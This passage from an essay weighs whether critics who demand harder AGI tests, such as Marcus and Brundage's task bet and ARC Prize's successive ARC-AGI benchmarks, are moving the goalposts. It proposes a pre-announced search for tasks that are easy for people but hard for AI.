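To critics, this looks like moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls this the biggest mistake that independent experts keep making, and gives Marcus as an example. Marcus helped develop the Hendrycks definition, but he answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. Success on eight would count as strong evidence of AGI. Forrester says several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage made their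 bet at the end of 2024, before the Hendrycks definition appeared, so the charge that Marcus shifted his position after Astra is unfair. But it does seem odd to require an AI to do things that almost no person can do before calling it as intelligent as people.

Musser describes an older version of the habit. Whenever a program mastered something that people had thought required intelligence, such as chess or Go, researchers redefined intelligence to exclude machines.

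ARC Prize has a good defence, because it changed the test but kept the definition. A doctor who still suspects an illness after one test comes back clear can order another without redefining the illness. ARC Prize also said before anyone passed ARC-AGI-3 that passing wouldn't prove AGI. Its publicity was less careful, if Semafor is right that the foundation presented the test as one that would signal when true AGI arrived. A reader who had seen only that description could fairly feel that the standard had changed in September.

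The method is weak because it has no clear stopping point. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can find a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Failure to find one might only mean that the designers hadn't looked for long enough. A determined designer could probably also find tasks that most adults find easy but some perfectly intelligent adults find hard, such as recognising faces.

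ARC Prize could fix this by announcing the rules of the search beforehand. It might give several independent teams a year and a fixed budget to find tasks that, say, 80% of adults learn within an hour and that the best available models fail on their first attempt. It would publish the average human result, not only whether anyone succeeded. Many such tasks would show that the gap was still large, but if the teams found almost none, including among social tasks and tasks that last for weeks, ARC Prize would have good evidence that the gap had closed and would already be committed to saying so.

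ARC Prize's current plans could strengthen the goalposts objection. It says it is exploring how its next tests might evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and open-ended innovation. Ordinary people can't redesign their own brains, and few make original discoveries. A model's failure on such a test may be important, but it won't show a gap between AI and ordinary people unless the test includes kinds of innovation that ordinary people manage, such as inventing a game for bored children or finding a new use for a broken chair.
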